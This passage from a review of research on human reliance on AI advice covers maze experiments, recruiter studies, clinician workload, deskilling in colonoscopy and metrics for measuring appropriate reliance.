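| 3 | Hard maze, highlighted path | Hard maze, path turns blue at wall | 39.8 (3.8 to 152) |
| 4 | Hard maze, 1-cent bonus | Hard maze, 50-cent bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | Hard maze, no explanation | Hard maze, highlighted path | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

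The researchers do not name the scale of these numbers, which look like log-odds. If they are, the 1.74 for hard mazes in Study 1 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path. The estimate for the blue path is enormous because nobody in that group over-relied, so it is not a precise measure of the effect.

In Study 4, highlighting the path, which made errors easier to find, reduced over-reliance more than paying 50 times as much for a correct answer, though even the higher bonus was only 50 cents. If the reported effects are read as log-odds, the highlighted path cut the odds of over-reliance by a factor of about 12, and the higher bonus cut them by a factor of about 2.5.

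Study 5 used effort discounting to measure how much 76 people valued explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with a suggestion and an explanation. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed with their choices over five questions. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones (interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written list (10 to 28). The sums were tiny, as 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes and 5 cents on easy ones. Still, someone who planned to accept every suggestion would have had no reason to give up credits for an explanation, so some participants probably meant to use the explanations.

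Many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because the explanations did not make the AI's answers much easier to check. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the ingredients. Estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up is hardly easier than guessing the total.

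The highlighted path in a maze is also unusually informative because it shows the whole route, and a wrong route visibly crosses a wall. Software that highlights part of a brain scan shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the bright spot is blood.

### Better advice and the effort people make

The checking model predicts that people will make less effort when the AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a similar model and tests it on professional recruiters. In that model, a recruiter who makes the effort always decides correctly. She makes the effort only if her chance of being wrong without it is greater than the cost of the effort. This is the same rule as above, with q and V both equal to 1.

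In this model, the recruiter's accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves. If the AI is useless, she examines every applicant and makes no mistakes. She also makes none when the AI is perfect, because she follows it. In between, she sometimes follows wrong advice because she has not made the effort to examine the applicant.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. He constructed the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how each person had scored on a mathematics test. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always. Those with an AI read a description of its accuracy, and all recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. They practised on 12 applications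 with feedback, and the results come from the other 32.

Recruiters without an AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85 per cent AI spent about the same time, and those with the 75 per cent AI spent about 10 seconds longer, so the better AI reduced effort only relative to the weaker one. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of clicks to open parts of an application, did not differ reliably between the two AI groups. Recruiters followed the better AI on roughly 74 per cent of applications and the weaker one on 53 per cent.

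The evidence that this made the recruiters' decisions worse is weak. Their interview decisions were right about 72 per cent of the time with no AI, 74 per cent with the better AI and 75 per cent with the weaker one. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The group with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point score that also counted how confident recruiters were in their decisions, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

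Collins (2024) observes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had followed the better AI. Overriding it reduced their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. In the checking model's terms, q was below p, so their effort was wasted. Dell'Acqua's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that effort always leads to the right answer.

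Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in percentages. Recruiters read that the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have influenced the recruiters as much as the percentages did. He expects the difference in time to hold up in a repeat of the experiment, but not the difference in accuracy.

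Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, so they were right only about 85 per cent of the time. A wish to save effort cannot explain these rejections, because the recruiters had read that the AI was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and following it would have earned them the best bonus for the least work.

AI input can also make people work harder. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, show how this could happen in a mathematical model of limited attention. Before examining a case, a person believes with some probability μ that, for example, a patient is ill. She can learn more by examining the case, but each unit of information costs her λ. This cost is higher when she is rushed or doing several things at once. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing, the formula that Boyacı and colleagues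 give for her choices implies that she examines the case only if:

1 / (1 + e^(1/λ)) < μ < e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

Outside these limits, she is already confident enough to decide without looking. If λ is 0.5, the limits are 0.12 and 0.88. If λ is 1, they are 0.27 and 0.73.

Suppose a radiologist believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a scan shows a bleed. She examines it if she has plenty of time (λ = 0.5), but clears it without looking if she is in a hurry (λ = 1). If software raises her estimate to 50 per cent, she examines the scan even when she is in a hurry, so the software has made her work harder. If it had raised her estimate to 80 per cent, she would have reported a bleed without looking. Boyacı and colleagues conclude that even highly accurate input can increase effort, and that this happens when people have the least attention to spare.

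In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report an online experiment in which people judged factual claims with the help of AI predictions. Their plan for its second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to judge eight claims under each of several information conditions, so that the researchers could compare how the same person judged claims when the AI provided different information.

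Participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, as the checking model predicts, but they still gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the underweighting more to participants' overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI. The same overconfidence could explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected nearly perfect advice. Someone who overestimates q will check too often and override good advice, even if she dislikes effort.

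Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases this way rather than from showing people the predictions.

### Strategic choice or bias

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Two other explanations treat it as a bias. In one, anchoring, people start from the AI's answer and adjust too little away from it. In the other, they accept advice quickly and intuitively, without analysing it. The researchers object that these explanations make over-reliance seem inevitable, although people often notice and correct a computer's suggestions. Few people, for example, would answer an important email from their boss with an automatically suggested reply.

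Anchoring alone does not easily explain the maze results. All the participants saw the AI's answer, so if anchoring were the only cause of over-reliance, a larger bonus should have made little difference. The larger bonus reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and anchoring may account for some of what remained.

Fast thinking is harder to distinguish from a strategic choice, because intuition saves effort and people can switch to slower analysis when a question seems important enough. The bonus may have worked by prompting that switch. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to see people keep accepting wrong advice when checking takes almost no effort and they have good reason to check. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit came close to meeting these conditions. They followed most of the aid's wrong directives although they knew that the gauges in front of them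 were accurate. But they had several displays to monitor at once, so even a glance at a gauge took attention from something else.

Some results fit both explanations. In an experiment described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that people over-relied on the AI less when the task's design forced them to think, for instance by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Buçinca and colleagues based these measures on the distinction between fast and slow thinking, while Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the measures make relying on the AI take more effort.

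Critics could object that the cost account can explain anything after the fact. A researcher can say that people who didn't check must have found that checking took more effort than it seemed to, and that people who did check must have seen some benefit. The history of the maze studies shows that this danger is real. Before those studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two others with similar predictions, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia. They stopped both early because the effects did not appear to be large. They later argued that five paragraphs had not been hard enough, because many participants reported skimming them. When the highlighted path failed to help on medium mazes, they again suggested that the task may have been too easy.

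Researchers can answer this objection by measuring the cost of effort separately and using it to predict behavior. Study 5 does this in part. People valued the highlighted path more than the written list, and people in Study 2 had also over-relied less with the path. But people valued the path more on medium mazes than on easy ones, although it had not clearly reduced over-reliance on either. The studies also do not show whether the people who find effort most costly check least. Testing this would be difficult because, as *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* explains, the cost of effort depends on both the person and the task, and researchers have not established how it rises with task difficulty.

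Another objection is that people who solve mazes online lack professional expertise, and nobody suffers if they choose the wrong exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that their findings may not carry over to high-stakes work. In defence of the account, professionals also have limited time and attention, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did spend longer on each application when their AI was less reliable. But those recruiters had only a small bonus at stake, and the applicants were not waiting for a job. In medicine, checking may also leave the doctor uncertain. Tracing a path through a maze shows whether it crosses a wall, but a radiologist can study a faint shadow for several minutes and still not know what it is. If checking rarely settles the question, the radiologist gains little from it, even when the advice is often wrong.

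People may also not choose at all whether to check advice, because checking never occurs to them. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that people may weigh the effort of checking against its benefits without being aware of it. Results from the demand selection task partly support this, because participants come to prefer the easier pattern although nobody has told them that it is easier or asked them to save effort.

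But this reply makes "strategic choice" a weaker claim, because a habit could produce the same behaviour. If a radiologist skims unflagged scans out of habit, that works for the average scan, but she would have no reason to slow down for an unusual one on which the software is likely to fail.

If people are choosing whether to check advice, they should respond at once when the stakes suddenly change, whereas a habit should take time to change. In Study 4 of the maze experiments, the bonus changed halfway through a short session, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the half that paid more. This suggests that they were choosing, at least when the researchers told them exactly what a correct answer was worth.

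## Perceived effort and the costs people do not notice

A professional deciding whether to check a piece of advice has to go by how much effort she expects checking to take. Suppose a language model drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay, and the doctor considers comparing the summary with the full record. She thinks this will be tedious (her expected effort). If she goes ahead, she may open six documents (the work done), spend four minutes on them (the time taken) and find the job easier than she feared (the felt effort).

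Time and effort can change independently. Waiting for a slow computer takes time but little effort, while difficult mental arithmetic can take a lot of effort in a minute. A doctor feels the effort of checking a summary only once she has started, so that feeling cannot affect her decision to check it. It probably does affect how much effort she expects checking the next one to take.

### How researchers measure effort

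Researchers usually measure felt effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. The full version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. Many studies use only some of them. The average across scales is hard to interpret because it can fall when a doctor feels less rushed or more successful, even if she is thinking just as hard.

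Response times avoid the problems of self-report but are also ambiguous. When Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application with the weaker AI, they may have been examining the applicants more carefully, or they may have been unsure what to do with the advice.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure the work itself. Their software records a person's keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and language models turn the recording into a list of steps, such as writing some code or testing it. For each step that involved AI, a language model estimates what steps an average person would have taken to get the same result without it. If n is the number of steps the person took and m is the estimated number without AI, then:

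offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

For example, a programmer finishes a job in 10 steps and uses AI for two of them. If each of those two would have taken five steps by hand, the whole job would have taken 18, and her score is 8 ÷ 18, or 0.44.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.45 in that group and 0.31 in the other (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI differed less clearly (15 per cent against 5, p = 0.07), and NASA-TLX workload ratings were almost identical (3.63 and 3.56). Developers with one hour handed over more of their work without reporting a lighter load, perhaps because the deadline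 added as much strain as the AI removed.

The score weights all steps equally and misses thinking that leaves no trace on the computer. It also depends on a language model's estimate about an average person, who may be much faster or slower than the developer. Human raters judged more than 85 per cent of a sample of these estimates plausible.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean someone relied on AI too much. Developers with higher scores tended to understand their own finished code less well, but the correlation was very weak (r = −0.145). It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out the 30 per cent of participants who had both fairly high scores and good understanding. Several of those participants had used AI for features they did not know how to build themselves, and one described planning back and forth with the model.

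### The speedup illusion

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can predict how much time AI will save them. They recruited 1,237 US adults online and wrote 24 short tasks, half easy and half harder. One easy task was to name an Olympic medallist, and the harder version was to name ten. Other tasks included summarising an article and explaining how to boil an egg.

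The researchers asked 401 participants to read the tasks and predict how long each would take them alone and with help. For some the helper was an AI, and for others it was another participant, described as highly intelligent. The other 836 participants did the tasks, alone or with a chat window connected to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A hidden timer recorded how long they took, and they answered five NASA-TLX questions after each task. The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers, which made up 6.3 per cent of answers from people working alone and 4.0 per cent from people with AI.

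On average, people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task, and an intelligent stranger to save them 17. Their predictions for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds. But participants who used the AI took 58 seconds longer than people had predicted, and overall they were no faster than those who worked alone. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks but no measurable time on the easy ones. The researchers found a significant time saving on only three of the 24 individual tasks.

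Participants were most wrong about a logic problem. They predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but it made them almost two minutes slower. GPT-4o tended to give long answers in formal notation, and participants spent most of the extra time trying to understand them.

Ratings of felt effort were 0.61 points lower with AI on a seven-point scale, and the reduction was statistically significant on 15 of the 24 tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that AI "always leads to effort reduction but not time reduction". "Always" is too strong, since the reduction was not statistically significant on the other nine tasks, but AI clearly reduced effort on many more tasks than it sped up.

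Yu and colleagues suggest that people expect AI to save time because it saves effort, and some of their results are consistent with this. People who said they disliked thinking expected AI to save more time, whereas how often people used AI made no difference to their errors. Participants who pasted the instructions straight into the chat window reported slightly less effort but did not finish sooner. However, nobody in the study predicted effort. The researchers also compared one group's average predictions with another group's average times, so they could not tell whether the people who felt the most relief also misjudged time the most. People may also have pictured the AI's reply, which took about three seconds, and forgotten about writing the request and reading the answer.

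Professionals can make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower at coding, although the programmers had expected to be faster. Both experiments are about using AI rather than checking its answers. But a professional would notice an error while reading the answer, so if she allows too little time for the whole AI-assisted task, she may cut the checking short.

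### What people say about their own effort at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. They also said their thinking shifted toward verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task.

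This matches what the reminder experiments found about confidence, and it comes from real work. But a worker who says that AI saved her effort is comparing what she did with what she imagines she would have done without it. Her rating would be the same whether the AI did the groundwork well or she skipped the checking. She also can't report an error she didn't notice. The cause of the link with confidence is unclear too. People may think less because they are confident in the AI, or they may feel confident about it on routine work that needs little thought anyway.

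### Clinicians' workload with AI

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals. All the studies used established questionnaires on workload or burnout, and 13 evaluated software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

Note-drafting software generally reduced strain. In one randomised trial, 238 doctors used one of two products, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or continued to work as usual. Doctors with either product reported a lower task load. Nabla also reduced the time its users spent on notes by 9.5 per cent. DAX Copilot made no significant difference to that time, although its users reported the larger fall in task load.

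Gong and colleagues combined two other studies and estimated that note-drafting software reduced felt effort by 1.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.16). They also combined three studies and estimated that the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.25 to 0.86). These studies compared clinicians before and after they started using the software, mostly without a control group, and many participants were volunteers keen to try it. Gong and colleagues calculated that the odds ratio in a new setting could plausibly range from 0.06 to 3.82, so the software might not reduce burnout there.

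AI that interprets images or issues alerts had mixed effects on workload. After a children's emergency department introduced software that warns of sepsis, staff workload rose from 43 to 57 on the NASA-TLX. In a German hospital, software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans did not significantly change radiologists' workload ratings, although reading times rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, which the review elsewhere links to complex cases. Doctors and nurses in a simulation reported less workload when software guided them through a massive blood transfusion than when they followed paper instructions (57.1 against 64.5). The review is inconsistent about a mobile guide for paediatricians. Mental demand fell by nearly half in one of its tables, but workload did not fall according to its discussion.

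Gong and colleagues suggest that image and alert software can add to workload because clinicians have to verify its output, an effort they call the verification burden. But none of the 21 studies measured this burden directly with a validated questionnaire.

This is a serious gap in the argument that effort drives clinicians' reliance on AI, because total workload does not show how hard checking is or how much of it people do. A doctor whose software drafts her notes may feel less strain because she no longer types them, or because she signs them without reading them. Her workload would be lowest if she did no checking. The sepsis alerts may have raised workload because staff investigated them carefully, or because constant interruptions wore them out. These studies therefore give no value for c, the cost of checking in the previous section's model.

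Researchers could test the claim by asking clinicians how much effort they expect it would take to check a piece of advice, then recording what they look at before they accept or reject it. They could also make some advice easier to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with mazes, and see whether clinicians then accept fewer errors. Some radiologists have stopped consulting an AI because it took so much work to reconcile its advice with their own view, so effort may lead some clinicians to ignore the AI rather than accept its advice unchecked.

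### Losing skill at colonoscopy

Accepting advice may also do harm that nobody notices at the time. If a doctor lets software search or reason for her, she gets less practice and may become worse at doing it herself. She would then be less able to catch the software's errors. In the checking model, this lowers q, her chance of being right when she checks, so she has even less reason to check.

The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen during the procedure. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

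*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the adenoma detection rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

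All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the media release on Scimex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that the fall in detection rate appeared at several centres and among most of the endoscopists, and that it pointed to a real change in behaviour. Romańczyk speculated to Fortune (2025) that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. The doctors had no AI advice during these colonoscopies, so they cannot have over-relied on it by following wrong advice. He may mean that they had got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively without them. A doctor with this habit may still be able to search well, so a lower detection rate does not necessarily mean she has lost the skill.

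AI may also not have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that other factors may have influenced the result. The patients may have changed between the autumn and the winter, for example. Press material republished by Digitpatrox reports that endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies when they used AI, which is also below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before AI arrived. This gives some reason to suspect a change in patients, because the rates with and without AI would both fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas. However, the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 is small enough to be chance, and the AI may have only partly made up for less careful searching.

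*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

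With AI, the seven less experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 39.5 per cent of colonoscopies, up from 31.9 per cent. The six experienced endoscopists did not improve. After the clinics withdrew the AI, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

| | Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all with over 2,000 colonoscopies | Six with over 1,000 colonoscopies and seven with 100 to 1,000 |
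| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| AI use in the "after" period | Continued on other dates | Withdrawn |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

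The Norwegian result makes a large, lasting loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced endoscopists, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall in detection from about 28 per cent to about 23. A loss that affected only polyps smaller than 5 mm would not appear in the figures. The odds ratios for Norway are not adjusted for differences between patients. In the final phase, more patients had symptoms, and the less experienced endoscopists saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. Detection was higher in older patients and lower in those with bowel disease, so these changes could have hidden a decline.

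The apparent rise among the less experienced endoscopists, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, is misleading for another reason. The three who had the lowest detection rates at the start together performed only 56 colonoscopies in the final phase, so the group's average rose partly because its weaker members contributed less to it. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between endoscopists, was 1.03, indicating almost no change. Less experienced endoscopists might also be expected to improve over a study lasting several years, which could have offset some loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time.

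Both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, so they may have carried a habit of less active searching into the colonoscopies they did without it. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it and may have gone back to their old way of searching within a few weeks. Neither study had a control group of endoscopists who never used AI over the same period, to show how much detection changes anyway with the season, the patients and the doctors' growing experience.

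### Novices who learn with AI

AI may harm beginners more than experienced doctors, because beginners could come to depend on it before they have learned to work without it. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. Medical students with no experience of reading scans learned to judge whether a spot on a lung scan was cancer. The AI highlighted the spot, described its features and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 test scans.

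In the first experiment, 336 students attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, in which the teacher either did or did not show them the AI's output. They then diagnosed the 30 test scans with or without AI.

| | Diagnosed without AI | Diagnosed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Workshop without AI** | 68% correct | 75% correct |
| **Workshop with AI** | 71% correct | 81% correct |

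Seeing the AI's output in the workshop made students about three percentage points more accurate when they later worked alone, because they raised fewer false alarms. They also caught fewer of the cancers, by about five percentage points. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance, but a drop that large would matter a great deal in a clinic.

Training with the AI in the workshop also made students more likely to accept its correct advice, but no better at spotting its errors. When the AI was right, students who had trained with it disagreed with it on 16 per cent of scans, compared with 23 per cent for those who had not. When it was wrong, both groups followed it about a third of the time.

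The second experiment, with 240 other students, tested whether using AI helps people who later have to work without it. One group had AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On those last scans they were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for students who had never had AI. Another group, who had seen only the highlighted spots and the probabilities in their workshop and had no AI afterwards, were right 82 per cent of the time.

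He and colleagues think the students learned because they still had to combine the AI's output with what they saw in the scan. The AI's probabilities also usually indicated correctly which spots were cancer, so the students could compare each answer with the image. Students who heard the true diagnosis from a teacher after every scan might have learned just as much. The researchers also tested the students soon after they had used the AI, on a small set of scans, so the results cannot show what years of daily use would do. They also don't show whether an experienced radiologist would lose skill, since the students had hardly any to lose.

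## How reliance is measured in clinicians

He and colleagues counted rejections of right advice and acceptances of wrong advice separately, so they could describe how their students used the AI. Studies of practising clinicians rarely do this. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used AI on a clinical task. Thirty-three of them measured performance, usually as the share of correct decisions. Twenty measured attitudes such as trust, 18 measured what the clinicians did with the advice, and only five measured all three.

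A study that measures only performance does not show the reason for its result. If doctors' accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, the AI may have corrected five errors in every hundred decisions, or it may have corrected 15 and caused ten.

Of the 18 studies that measured actions, eight recorded how often clinicians agreed with the AI. Seven recorded whether or how much clinicians changed their decisions after seeing the advice. Two counted how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

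Self-reports are a poor substitute for observing how much people rely on a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI followed it more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and their ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

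Suppose a dermatologist judges 100 photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, then sees an AI's answers and may change her own. Her first answers match the AI's on 80 photographs, and 76 of those matching answers are right. They disagree on the other 20, where the AI is right on 12 and the dermatologist is right on eight. She switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 20. Nine of these switches correct an error, and six replace a right answer with a wrong one.

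The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's:

agreement rate = decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

Her agreement rate is 95 per cent, but 80 of the 95 matches existed before she saw any advice. The rate also depends on how hard the photographs are. If she and the AI had initially disagreed on 40 photographs instead of 20, and she had switched to its answer just as readily, her agreement rate would have been 90 per cent, even though she was no more sceptical of the AI.

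The switch rate leaves out the cases on which the two agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula:

switch rate = decisions switched to the AI's answer ÷ decisions on which the two first disagreed

The dermatologist's switch rate is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent. Raees and Papangelis describe the measure more loosely, as the percentage of decisions that people change, which would be 15 per cent here. Switch rates from two studies are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same denominator.

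Some decisions are quantities, such as a drug dose, and a doctor can move part of the way towards the advice. Two of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first chooses 40 mg, the AI recommends 60 mg and she settles on 45 mg, she has moved 5 mg of the 20 mg towards the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. If the AI had recommended 42 mg and she had rounded up to 45 mg, the weight would have been 2.5.

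Doctors with very different habits can also have the same average weight. A doctor who adopts the AI's dose for half her patients and ignores it for the rest averages 0.5, as does a doctor who always chooses a dose midway between her own and the AI's. If both would have prescribed 40 mg and the AI mistakenly recommends 400 mg, the first doctor prescribes either 40 mg or 400 mg, and the second prescribes 220 mg.

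None of these three measures accounts for whether the advice was right. A high switch rate could mean the dermatologist recognises good advice, or that she gives in whenever the AI contradicts her.

### Separating right advice from wrong

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates to tell these apart. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

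RAIR = errors corrected by adopting the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

The dermatologist adopted the AI's answer on nine of the 12 photographs where it was right and she was wrong, so her RAIR is 75 per cent. She kept her own answer on two of the eight where she was right and the AI was wrong, so her RSR is 25 per cent. Both rates would be 100 per cent if she always chose the correct answer from the two.

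Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because agreement in those cases doesn't show reliance. If both were wrong and the person then finds the right answer, the correction is useful, but she didn't reach it by relying on either first answer.

RAIR and RSR are most informative together. The dermatologist adopted 75 per cent of the right advice that contradicted her and 75 per cent of the wrong advice (six of eight). Someone who switched at random in three out of four disagreements would, on average, have the same RAIR and RSR as she did. A person is telling good advice from bad only if their RAIR and RSR add up to more than 100 per cent.

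In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Without these explanations, RAIR was 29.6 per cent and RSR 71.9 per cent. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants adopted about 30 per cent of right advice and 28 per cent of wrong advice, so they mostly kept their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong.

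With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9 per cent (p = 0.05), while RSR, at 69.5 per cent, did not change significantly. The two add up to 108 per cent, which suggests that explanations slightly helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Some studies combine both kinds of case in a single score, which makes this check impossible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them distinguish right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, a combined score can rise simply because people accept more advice, right or wrong.

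RAIR and RSR are matters of degree, so Schemmer and colleagues add a test for whether reliance is appropriate overall. A person passes if she is more accurate with the AI's advice than she is alone and than the AI is alone. The dermatologist fails because she was right about 87 photographs with advice, which is more than the 84 she got right alone but fewer than the 88 the AI got right.

### How much accuracy is lost, and why

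The AI did better than the dermatologist, but that does not necessarily mean she should have followed it more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains why, pointing out a contradiction in earlier research. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. But when researchers look for the cause, they often find that people accepted the AI's errors.

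Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In a decide-first study, this is the same as the switch rate. They compare it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case and picks the answer with the higher expected value. They call a reliance level above the ideal "over-reliance" and one below it "under-reliance". Because the reliance level is a probability, neither term applies to a single decision.

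Suppose that ten of the dermatologist's 20 disagreements with the AI are about sharp photographs and ten are about blurred ones. The AI is right about nine of the sharp photographs and three of the blurred ones. An ideal decision-maker would accept the AI's answer on the sharp photographs and the dermatologist's on the blurred ones, which gives 9 + 7 = 16 right answers and a reliance level of 50 per cent. The dermatologist's level was 75 per cent, so she over-relied in Guo and colleagues' sense.

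She got 11 of the 20 right. Guo and colleagues divide the five answers she lost into two parts, using four scores:

- The baseline (R₀) is the better score of always following the AI and never following it. Here it is 12.
- The benchmark (R) is the ideal decision-maker's score, 16.
- The constrained benchmark (Rᵐ) is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. To follow the AI 15 times, the ideal decision-maker would choose the ten sharp photographs and five of the blurred ones, and would expect 9 + 1.5 + 3.5 = 14 right answers.
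- The person's actual score (B) is 11.

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

The dermatologist's reliance loss is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, because she followed the AI too often. Her discrimination loss is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, because she followed it on the wrong photographs. Both losses are fractions of the most that anyone could gain by combining her answers with the AI's. The two losses add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline.

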